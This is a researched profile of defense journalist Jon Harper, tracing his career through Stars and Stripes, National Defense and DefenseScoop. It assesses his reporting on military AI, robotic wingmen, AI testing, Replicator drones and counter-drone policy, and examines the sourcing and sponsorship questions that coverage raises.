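# Jon Harper: career of a defense journalist and his reporting on military AI

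## Who is Jon Harper, and which publications has he worked for?

Jon Harper is an American journalist who covers military technology. He is editor-in-chief of DefenseScoop, a news website about how the US Department of Defense buys, develops and uses that technology. The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. DefenseScoop is a trade publication on defense and government technology, written more for officers, officials and contractors than for the general public.

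Harper's beat, the subject he regularly covers, has been the US military at all three of his known employers. He reported for Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for American troops, then edited at National Defense, a magazine published by a defense industry association, and in 2022 joined Scoop News Group, the company behind DefenseScoop. His recent work frequently refers to drones and autonomy. A drone is an aircraft, boat or vehicle with no crew aboard, controlled by a remote operator or its own software. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing each step.

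Little biographical material on Harper exists. His three-sentence staff biography, DefenseScoop's *Jon Harper*, includes his X handle but omits his education and every earlier job. The order of his career is clear enough, but several of the dates are ranges, and the early ones are missing.

### Stars and Stripes

Harper's dates at Stars and Stripes are undocumented, as is his exact title there. He had moved on to National Defense by 2021.

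Stars and Stripes belongs to the Defense Media Activity, the Pentagon's media organization, but it operates under the First Amendment like any private newspaper, which makes it unique among the news outlets that the Pentagon authorizes. It describes itself as "editorially independent of interference from outside its own editorial chain-of-command," meaning that its editors, rather than generals or Pentagon officials, are supposed to decide what runs.

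The Pentagon pays for roughly half of the paper's annual budget, and advertising and subscriptions cover the rest. Most of the Pentagon's share goes toward printing the paper and delivering it to troops around the world, including those in war zones, who receive it free. The subsidy therefore seems to pay more for distribution than for coverage, though a paper that lost half its budget would still have to cut something. The paper's employees work for a Pentagon body, and it advertises vacancies on the federal government's hiring site. Harper probably held an ordinary staff job, in which case he began by covering the department that employed him.

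Its readers are service members and their families, veterans, contractors and the Pentagon's civilian employees. The paper says it has about 1.4 million readers and visitors a day. For most of its history it served as a hometown newspaper for Americans stationed overseas. It still sells copies on bases in Europe and the Pacific, but most of its online readers are now in the United States. It has bureaus in Tokyo, Washington and Kaiserslautern, Germany.

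Union soldiers printed four issues of the first *Stars and Stripes* on a captured press in Missouri in 1861. The army revived the paper in Paris in 1918 and again in London in April 1942, and it has published continuously since the Second World War. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Europe, enforced a hands-off policy toward the paper during that war and defended it against complaints. Civilian journalists gradually replaced most of the soldiers on the staff after 1945, which made the paper a place where a civilian reporter could learn the military beat. In August 2026, years after Harper had left, the Pentagon dismissed the paper's editor-in-chief, its publisher and a reporter, Noveck (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Stars and Stripes editor, reporter fired for insubordination after doing CBS interview*.

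### National Defense

Harper was managing editor of National Defense. In most newsrooms, the managing editor runs daily production, which includes assigning stories, editing copy and making sure stories are accurate and on time. The editor-in-chief ranks higher, sets the overall direction and makes the final decisions. On a small staff, the managing editor usually writes as well, and Harper did.

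The evidence for the title is thin. It comes from Prowly's *Jon Harper*, an entry in a commercial database that public relations staff use to find journalists to pitch. Such entries go out of date, and this one clearly had, because it still listed him at National Defense when the articles under his name were around four years old. The entry is decent evidence that he held the job, but it doesn't show when he left.

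One of Harper's headlines is about the fate under the Biden administration of the F-15EX, a fighter jet that the Trump administration had backed, so he was writing for the magazine after January 2021. He must have left between then and the spring of 2022, when his work began to appear elsewhere, unless the two jobs overlapped. His start date is undocumented.

Identifying the Harper in the database as the same man is also an inference, though a safe one. Scoop News Group did not name his previous employers when it introduced him in 2022 as one of several "seasoned defense tech journalists." But the name, narrow subject and timing all fit, as does the job title, which he kept when he changed publications.

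National Defense belongs to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), whose members include arms makers. Small Wars Journal's *National Defense Magazine*, a short profile of the publication, describes NDIA as an association for the US government and the defense industry. NDIA connects officials and military professionals with people in industry, and it also includes organizations that represent the armed forces, homeland security and first responders. The magazine's readers presumably come from these same groups. Members' dues and advertising usually fund association magazines, and in this field much of both likely comes from companies that want Pentagon contracts.

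Harper's move from Stars and Stripes to a trade magazine changed his audience from soldiers, who want news about soldiers, to contractors, who want to know what the Pentagon will buy next and how much money Congress will provide. For example, some 2021 headlines under his name carried forecasts of growth in federal spending on information technology and in the budget for classified space programs.

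The magazine's publisher had a stake in the industry that its journalists covered. Readers should know that, just as readers of Stars and Stripes should know who publishes that paper, but it does not make the magazine a mouthpiece for the publisher's members.

### Scoop News Group and the launch of DefenseScoop

Scoop News Group is a private company in Washington that publishes news websites about government technology and runs events where officials and vendors meet. Its founder and chief executive is Goldy Kamali. Harper's first articles for the company ran on FedScoop, its site about federal government technology, apparently in April 2022.

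The April 2022 date is inferred from *Jon Harper*, his author page on FedScoop. The oldest group of articles there has no visible dates, but nearly all the pictures with them are in folders for April 2022. The subjects also fit that date, since two of the stories are about drones and robotic ships that the United States was sending to Ukraine, which Russia had invaded that February. The site added his portrait in May. An article or two from slightly earlier could exist, but April is the best estimate.

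Harper had been at FedScoop for only a few months when Scoop News Group (2022) announced DefenseScoop on September 13, 2022, with him as managing editor and Brandi Vincent and Mark Pomerleau as reporters. Billy Mitchell, already editor-in-chief of FedScoop, took the same role at the new site. Because Mitchell was responsible for both publications, Harper probably handled much of the daily running of DefenseScoop, and his biography from the period credits him with leading its team of journalists.

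DefenseScoop's stated purpose was to cover how the Pentagon and its suppliers acquire, develop and use technology. The company said it had covered the military for 14 years through FedScoop and its events, and had spent three years preparing a separate site because there was so much to write about. Kamali called DefenseScoop "the only defense publication in the country focused solely on innovation and technology." National Defense, which Harper had recently left, already covered 6G wireless networks and augmented reality, but it also covered refueling aircraft and logistics ships. DefenseScoop was new because it left out most defense topics other than technology.

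The intended readers range from information technology staff in the armed forces to senior political leaders at the Pentagon. The company also wanted the site to be a "trusted broker" of ideas and information for what it called the defense community, which includes people who sell to the military as well as those who serve in it.

The launch came midway through Defense Tech Week, a company festival that ran from September 12 to 16. Scoop News Group put attendance at more than 10,000 people across more than 40 events, the main one being the DefenseTalks conference on September 15. News and events were part of the same business from the start. The company's launch statement does not describe its income, but its sites carry advertising, and such conferences usually depend on sponsors that want to sell to the government.

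In the announcement, Kamali was frank about how close the company is to the people it covers, citing "long-standing friendships" with leaders of the defense community and events that give those leaders a platform to describe how they are transforming the country's defense. This was a chief executive promoting a product, and it is not evidence of how Harper or the reporters handled any particular story. But it does point to a tension in the business model, because the officials whom DefenseScoop questions in its articles are also the ones its parent company wants on stage in front of an audience of vendors.

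Such access can compromise a reporter, but it can also help, because officials at conferences say things about budgets and schedules that never appear in press releases. The only way to tell which effect is stronger is to read the articles.

### From managing editor to editor-in-chief

According to published biographies, Harper remained managing editor for at least two and a half years. He kept reporting during that time, and in April 2025 DefenseScoop (2025) congratulated him and Vincent on a regional award for breaking news. That same month, an earlier version of DefenseScoop's biography, *Jon Harper*, still listed his title as "Managing Editor" beside a notice that voting in a company awards program would close on April 18.

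The current version, which gives his title as "Editor-in-Chief", appears above a list of articles that includes a photograph taken on September 24, 2026, so he had the new title by that autumn. He was most likely promoted in the year and a half between the two versions, but the exact date is undocumented, as is whether he directly succeeded Mitchell.

The earlier end of that range is less certain because staff biographies are often out of date. FedScoop's *Jon Harper* still gave his old title, managing editor, when the company was taking votes for its 2026 awards. It also still described DefenseScoop, by then more than three years old, as the company's newest publication.

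## How did his reporting come to center on military AI and autonomy?

Harper probably came to focus on military AI and autonomy because the Pentagon made them a priority while he was covering it, and because he then joined a company that publishes only about government technology. He may also have liked the subject. His DefenseScoop biography doesn't include a reason for the specialization, so any explanation has to be inferred from dates and articles, and the evidence from before 2022 is patchy.

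Harper's headlines roughly show the shift toward military AI and autonomy. His known National Defense headlines from 2021 are the usual mix for a reporter covering military budgets and equipment in general. By the spring of 2022 he was writing about drones for Ukraine. Later headlines on his FedScoop page concern the Pentagon's shortage of people to test AI and the Air Force's plans for robotic wingmen, which are drones built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighter jets. This is a small sample, and he could easily have written about AI earlier.

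### Stars and Stripes

It is unclear how much Harper wrote about technology at Stars and Stripes. The paper reports on "matters affecting the members of the United States Armed Forces," according to its profile in Small Wars Journal. Those readers care about new technology mostly for how it affects their jobs, their safety or their next posting.

Drones were already appearing in military news as a detail in stories about other subjects. In May 2014, a blog reposted *US-Russia tension could affect space station, Air Force satellites* (2014) along with a story about the Army's plan to close a 400-soldier helicopter squadron in Washington state. The squadron flew the Kiowa, a small scout helicopter, and the Pentagon preferred to use drones and Apache attack helicopters for the Kiowa's reconnaissance work. The story was mostly about the soldiers, who would come home from South Korea and then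 move to other units or leave the Army. Harper is not known to have written it, but a reporter on his beat could have covered drones this way for years without becoming a technology specialist.

### The Pentagon's turn to AI

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a technology plan that became known as the third offset strategy. An "offset" makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter the larger Soviet army, and from the 1970s it developed stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own, so the Pentagon sought a new advantage, largely in robotics, autonomy and computing. Military writers, including Sadler in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, soon tied the plan to machine learning, in which software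 learns patterns from examples.

The plan was broad, and much of it was about the distant future. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, was a specific program to deal with drones recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's teams labeled objects such as vehicles in large numbers of images and used them to train software that picked out similar objects in new footage for analysts to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) described algorithms "designed to speed up the target identification process" as already playing a role in operations in Iraq and Syria. It also listed AI research in logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles, so a reporter covering almost any part of the military could run into the subject.

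In June 2018 the Pentagon ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate AI work across the armed forces. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who had overseen Maven. Competition with China was a major argument for moving faster. In a 2018 article, Weinbaum and Shanahan warned that China had pledged billions of dollars for AI over five years and that its military strategists were preparing for battles too fast for human decision-making. They also noted that the latest US national security and defense strategies both addressed AI and autonomy.

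The center made AI much easier for reporters to cover because it had a budget, contracts and officials who gave interviews.

### AI coverage at National Defense

In January 2018, less than a year after Maven began, *National Defense* published "Artificial Intelligence to Sort Through ISR Data Glut." The article described how the military and intelligence agencies were counting on machine learning and advanced computing to handle all the data they collected through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). Harper may have written it, but his byline is unconfirmed. If the article is his, he was covering military AI at least four years before he joined Scoop News Group.

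The article featured Will Rorrer of Harris, a defense contractor. The company's geospatial software business, now part of NV5, promoted the appearance on its website. It evidently thought that being in a National Defense article about AI was good for business, which suggests that the magazine's readers included potential customers.

Harper may also have written *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*, though his byline is again unconfirmed. The article covered "Harnessed Lightning," a study of Chinese military purchasing by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Daily Signal dates the study to October 2021, so the article came out near the end of Harper's time at the magazine or shortly after he left.

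Judging by public contracts, the study estimated that China's military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on systems that use AI. Its main purchases were for:

- intelligence analysis
- predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when equipment will break down
- information warfare
- navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles

Laboratories linked to the Chinese military were also researching target recognition and fire control (aiming and firing weapons). The study's analysts said this work might be used in lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

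The headline overstates the evidence. According to the study, actual Chinese spending was probably higher than estimated, because more of the money goes to research and development than to finished products. The Daily Signal argued that the true total is impossible to know, because China requires companies to merge their technology with the state's defense effort. The American total is also uncertain, since it depends on whether an aircraft with some AI software counts as AI spending. The article is good evidence that Chinese military AI was a serious and growing effort, but much weaker evidence that the two countries were spending the same amount.

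Harper's colleagues were writing about AI too. For *Services Infusing AI Into Air, Land, Sea Robots*, Mayfield interviewed Nand Mulchandani, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's chief technology officer. Mulchandani said that adversaries were "definitely applying AI to their operations" and that the technology could cut costs and improve soldiers' healthcare as well as make new weapons possible. In another National Defense story, excerpted by CSET, the Georgetown center's analyst Husanjot Chahal said Chinese leaders saw AI as a rare opportunity to surpass the United States. AI was evidently a subject for the whole magazine, so as managing editor Harper would have dealt with it even in weeks when he wrote about something else.

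### Why Harper specialized

The Pentagon's turn to AI best explains Harper's focus on the subject. It began before any AI article that might be his, and it also accounts for Mayfield's interest. But it doesn't explain why Harper specialized, since the Pentagon was still buying fighter jets and satellites in 2021 and he was still writing about them. The dates of his early career are also missing, so it is impossible to say where he was working when Hagel announced the third offset, or even when Maven began.

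His employers explain the narrower focus better. After 2017, the Pentagon purchases that National Defense's readers followed increasingly included AI, though the magazine still had plenty of room for ships and aircraft. Scoop News Group had much less room for them because its whole business was technology. A reporter who moved there from National Defense would have written more about software and drones, whatever his own preferences.

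Harper's own choice is hard to separate from his employer's focus, since he presumably knew what Scoop News Group published when he took the job. The company praised the experience of its launch team, which suggests that he already had a background in the subject, but this is weak evidence because the praise covered several people. An interview in which he explained the move would be better evidence than all of these inferences.

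Timing probably also helped. Harper's first known FedScoop articles appeared early in the war in Ukraine, which quickly made drones daily news. Any defense reporter starting a technology job then would have had good reason to write about them.

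## What has he reported on AI, autonomous weapons and drones since 2022?

Since April 2022 Harper has reported mostly on the Pentagon's goals for AI and drones and the obstacles to them. His spring 2024 headlines on DefenseScoop covered the Army's planned guidance on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and Microsoft's deployment of the GPT-4 model in a top-secret Pentagon cloud. In another story, the Air Force secretary said that AI agents had fought a human F-16 pilot roughly to a draw. Harper also wrote for DefenseScoop about a plan to shoot down as many as 50 drones in one demonstration and about a Navy shipyard in Japan that was considering AI tools.

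Five articles from 2022 and 2024 cover his main subjects in enough detail to judge them. Three carry his byline. The other two, both from 2022 and about human control of weapons, have no confirmed byline. They are probably his, because DefenseScoop had only a handful of journalists then and he had already written about robotic wingmen for FedScoop.

### Human control of weapons

On November 17, 2022, four Air Force generals told reporters at the Pentagon how airmen might direct robotic wingmen in combat. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022) appeared the next day. The generals had not settled the design, but the process they described went roughly like this:

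1. An airman plans the mission and gives the drone general instructions, probably with a tablet or buttons instead of a stick and throttle.
2. The drone takes off, flies in formation, finds its route and lands by itself.
3. When the drone has possible targets, the airman decides which to attack. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined an order such as "live, live, die," which would spare two and destroy the third.
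4. The drone fires only after a person has consented.

Major General R. Scott Jobe, who oversaw plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, said an airman might also have to approve some attacks that don't use missiles. Electronic warfare and cyberattacks are the usual examples. Jobe thought some of these tools could do as much harm as missiles if things went wrong.

The generals were less clear about how much control the person would have. A weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for approval before each attack. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack without approval, while a person supervises and can stop it. Jobe first promised a human on the loop and then one "in or on the loop," whereas Kunkel's description fits only a human in the loop. The article doesn't cover what happens when an enemy jams the radio link. The difference matters most then, because a drone that needs approval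 can't fire, but one that only needs supervision might.

Jobe's assurance was also temporary. He saw no way "right now" to field a fully autonomous drone that was both effective and consistent with American values and the law of armed conflict, and he expected a person to make the decision to attack "at least early on." Major General Heather Pringle, who ran the Air Force's research laboratory, wanted to keep looking for higher levels of autonomy. The article is good evidence of the plan for the first robotic wingmen, but not of a permanent limit on autonomy. The quotations seem reliable, since The War Zone, a military news site, reported Jobe's main remarks in almost the same words.

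The Air Force was also promising more than Pentagon policy required. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, to 2012. The directive calls for human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

Both the program and the directive have since changed. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* describes Fury, the robotic wingman built by the defense company Anduril, as already flying. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, and on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

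Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and retired Marine, wanted the military to adopt AI faster and also wanted international limits on it. He made both arguments at a Hudson Institute event in the second half of 2022, which is the subject of DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint*. (HASC is the House Armed Services Committee, on which he sat.)

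Moulton argued for speed by saying that AI already flies better than people in most cases. He cited simulated dogfights in which AI had beaten human pilots and pointed out that computers fly most of a commercial flight. The article attributed these claims to him and did not challenge them. The airline comparison is weak, because an autopilot follows a planned route through managed airspace while two pilots watch it. Harper's 2024 story about the F-16 supports Moulton's view better than anything Moulton cited.

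He argued for limits, saying AI weapons could become more dangerous than nuclear ones. Without a treaty, he said, countries that care less about civilian deaths would build more lethal weapons than the United States would allow itself, and the United States would lose. But a treaty would solve that problem only if those countries obeyed it, and the article cited unnamed officials and observers who doubted that China and Russia would follow such rules.

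Congress has since considered its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers one set of proposals from 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or helps plan attacks.

### Testing AI before troops use it

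In June 2022 Jon Elliott, who led testing at the Pentagon's new AI office, told a department symposium that he was struggling to find qualified people. He said the military never has enough testing experts and AI experts are in demand everywhere, so people who are both are very hard to hire. Harper's story, *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, first ran on FedScoop around June 8. It reported two remedies: teaching AI specialists how the military tests equipment, and teaching the military's testers how AI works, including the mathematics of neural networks.

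Elliott's best example was a truck, which the Army can drive 5,000 miles around a track to find out how reliable it is, because ordinary parts wear out with mileage. The Army learns much less from running the same test on a self-driving vehicle, because the software might complete every lap and then fail in the first unfamiliar situation.

Elliott was Harper's only source, and a testing chief has an interest in saying that the Pentagon needs more testers. Later evidence supports him, though. The Pentagon now has written guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but the testing office's website still describes the necessary methods and tools as "emerging." A writer for War on the Rocks, a national security publication, recently argued that the Pentagon still has to build the workforce it needs to adopt AI widely, and questioned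 whether it can evaluate systems before it deploys them.

### Buying and maintaining drones

Replicator was a Pentagon program to field thousands of drones by August 2025 to counter China's military buildup. The drones were supposed to be "attritable," meaning cheap enough to lose. *Military services face sustainment burdens from Replicator systems* (Harper, 2024), published on May 15, covers who would have to look after them.

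The Pentagon had just secured about $500 million for the first group of systems, which included exploding drones, robotic boats and counter-drone equipment. It wanted another $500 million for the following year. At a Senate hearing, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, said the armed forces had to do more than buy drones: they also had to maintain them, modernize them and work them into how troops prepare and fight. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, agreed, saying the technology "just doesn't really matter" without doctrine and training.

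The problem came partly from the way the Pentagon had set up Replicator. Officials in the defense secretary's office ran the program, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps would have to operate the drones for years afterward. As DefenseScoop reported, Congress had already required the Pentagon to explain what it would take to sustain each system through fiscal 2029. Doug Bush, the Army's acquisition chief, was more optimistic, because Replicator was speeding up production of a drone, the Switchblade 600, that the Army already had a program to buy. That was a good answer for the Switchblade, but not for systems without such a program behind them. (The article places the hearing on both Wednesday and Thursday, a small slip that an editor should have caught.)

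Replicator's second phase is about stopping drones. The Pentagon had announced the first purchase under that phase by January 2026, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) published a paper on the program. Another writer in War on the Rocks found that the military still has too few technicians, tools and forward repair sites to maintain large drone fleets.

Two days after the Replicator story, Harper covered a dispute over who in the Army should be in charge of drones. A House subcommittee wanted to create a Drone Corps, a separate branch for small and medium drones and the weapons used against them. It would have done research, provided specialized training and recruited people with the right skills. In DefenseScoop's *Senior Army leader throws cold water on lawmakers’ Drone Corps proposal* (2024), Army Undersecretary Gabe Camarillo objected that a new institution could distract from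 work already underway. The Army was giving commercial drones to three brigades to learn how soldiers could best use them, and Camarillo wanted those lessons first. He also said a new branch wouldn't help the Army buy anything faster.

Camarillo's argument is stronger on buying drones than on keeping skilled drone pilots, which was part of the lawmakers' case. Harper described the proposal fully from the draft bill but quoted none of its supporters, so Camarillo's argument went unanswered.

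The House passed the Drone Corps provision in June 2024, but Congress left it out of the final bill, according to War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal. The argument over how to organize drone forces has continued. In September 2026, Toropin (2026) reported on a letter in which lawmakers discussed the Army's scrapping of a drone unit and asked the service to keep up its momentum.

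### Defense against drones

Harper shared an award for work on mysterious drones in the United States. From late November 2024, people in New Jersey reported unidentified aircraft at night, some of them near military sites. DefenseScoop later promoted two articles from its coverage. Brandi Vincent wrote the first, *DOD poised to respond if unidentified drones over New Jersey*, published on December 12, 2024. Federal investigators told Vincent that they had not confirmed any of the reported visual sightings with electronic detection, so the public was probably mistaken about many of the aircraft. But a spokesperson for Naval Weapons Station Earle confirmed that drones had entered the base's airspace at least twice.

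The second article, dated December 14, appears to be Harper's account of federal officials' phone briefing for reporters. The Department of Defense published its own summary, in which a military spokesperson confirmed sightings at Earle and Picatinny Arsenal and called drones over bases "not a new issue for us."

The American Society of Business Publication Editors (ASBPE) gave Vincent and Harper its Mid-Atlantic silver award for online breaking news. ASBPE's *2025 Azbee Awards of Excellence Mid Atlantic Region Award Winners* (2025) lists BioPharma Dive as the gold winner, for a story about a failed drug. The silver is a respectable trade-press honor, but it recognized fast reporting on a confusing event rather than expertise in military AI.

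Harper returned to the subject on June 11, 2025, when he interviewed David Payne on stage at a Scoop News Group event in Washington. Payne managed counter-drone work at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. The interview was scheduled for 15 minutes. The only published quotation, in a post by Scoop News Group (2025), is evidently from Payne and is about stopping drones with as little collateral damage as possible. Limiting damage is a serious constraint inside the United States, where a missile or a falling drone could hit a house. The event program already listed Harper as editor-in-chief, so he was probably promoted between April and June 2025.

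Two months later the Pentagon set up a task force to coordinate its defenses against drones. The task force's director discussed it in an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Harper has continued to cover the subject, and one of his DefenseScoop headlines from around June 2026 was about the 7th Air Force's search for new counter-drone equipment.

### AI coverage under his editorship

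With Harper as editor-in-chief, DefenseScoop published a story by Vincent and Drew Lawrence about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service. They reported that military users had mixed reactions to the service and many questions about it. The story won a regional silver, according to ASBPE's *2026 Azbee Awards of Excellence Mid-Atlantic Region Award Winners* (2026).

The other story covered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) obtained a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in which Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies, particularly if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon was doing to reduce those risks. The rewrite followed a dispute earlier that year in which, according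 to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

### Whom he quotes

Nearly all of Harper's sources in the five articles from 2022 and 2024 are officials. The table counts people he quoted or paraphrased and leaves out brief mentions for background.

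| Subject | Where they spoke | Officials | Lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic wingmen | Pentagon press briefing | 4 | 0 |
| Moulton on military AI | Think tank event | 0 | 1 |
| AI testing | Pentagon symposium | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator upkeep | Senate hearing and press call | 4 | 1 |
| Drone Corps | Think tank event | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the twelve are military or Pentagon officials, and two are members of Congress. None works for a company, and none is an outside critic, such as an arms control campaigner or an independent engineer. Five articles are a small sample of four years' work, so the exact share means little, but the obvious explanation for the pattern is that each story began at an event where someone in government was speaking, and Harper wrote up what was said. Reporting this way produces accurate news quickly, but it is unlikely to reveal what the speakers left out.

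It also affects which risks appear. Murkowski worried about maintenance, Elliott about staffing and Camarillo about distraction. All three broadly wanted the programs to succeed and were describing what might go wrong. Moulton came closest to questioning the weapons themselves, although he wanted more of them. Nobody in the five articles argued that the United States shouldn't build autonomous weapons.

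### His own views

Harper has not stated his own view of AI risk in any known article, post or talk. He occasionally puts a source's point bluntly in his own words, as when he introduced Elliott's argument about the truck by writing that the usual way of testing weapons "won't cut it" for AI. His choice of subjects doesn't show much about his view either, because a reporter could have written all of these stories whether he feared autonomous weapons or admired them.

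### Sponsors and access

At the event where Harper interviewed Payne, government employees got in free and people from industry paid $125, according to GovEvents' *SNG Live* (2025). Scoop News Group's *SNG Live* (2025) invited companies to become sponsors. Journalists served as interviewers or moderators in most of the sessions, but the chief executive of Seekr, an AI company, had a ten-minute solo slot for a talk titled "Cognitive Warfare: Those with Superior AI Win." It is not documented whether Seekr paid for the slot.

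DefenseScoop also gives annual awards to leaders inside and outside the military. It has called them "defense visionaries," an awkward label for people a news outlet may have to investigate. One of the ASBPE awards DefenseScoop won in 2026, for a piece on "trusted autonomy," went to Scoop News Group's head of content strategy and a designer rather than to reporters.

DefenseScoop still published unwelcome news about the Pentagon. Harper reported the shortage of AI testers and the burden of maintaining Replicator drones, and his newsroom published Gallego's questions and the complaints about GenAI.mil. Access to officials helped with some of this reporting, since Elliott and LaPlante described the problems themselves.

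Sponsors are harder to rule out as an influence. The Replicator article names Anduril and AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, but does not criticize either company's products. That could reflect commercial caution, or the fact that the hearing was about the Pentagon. A better test would be to compare DefenseScoop's coverage of its sponsors with its coverage of their competitors.
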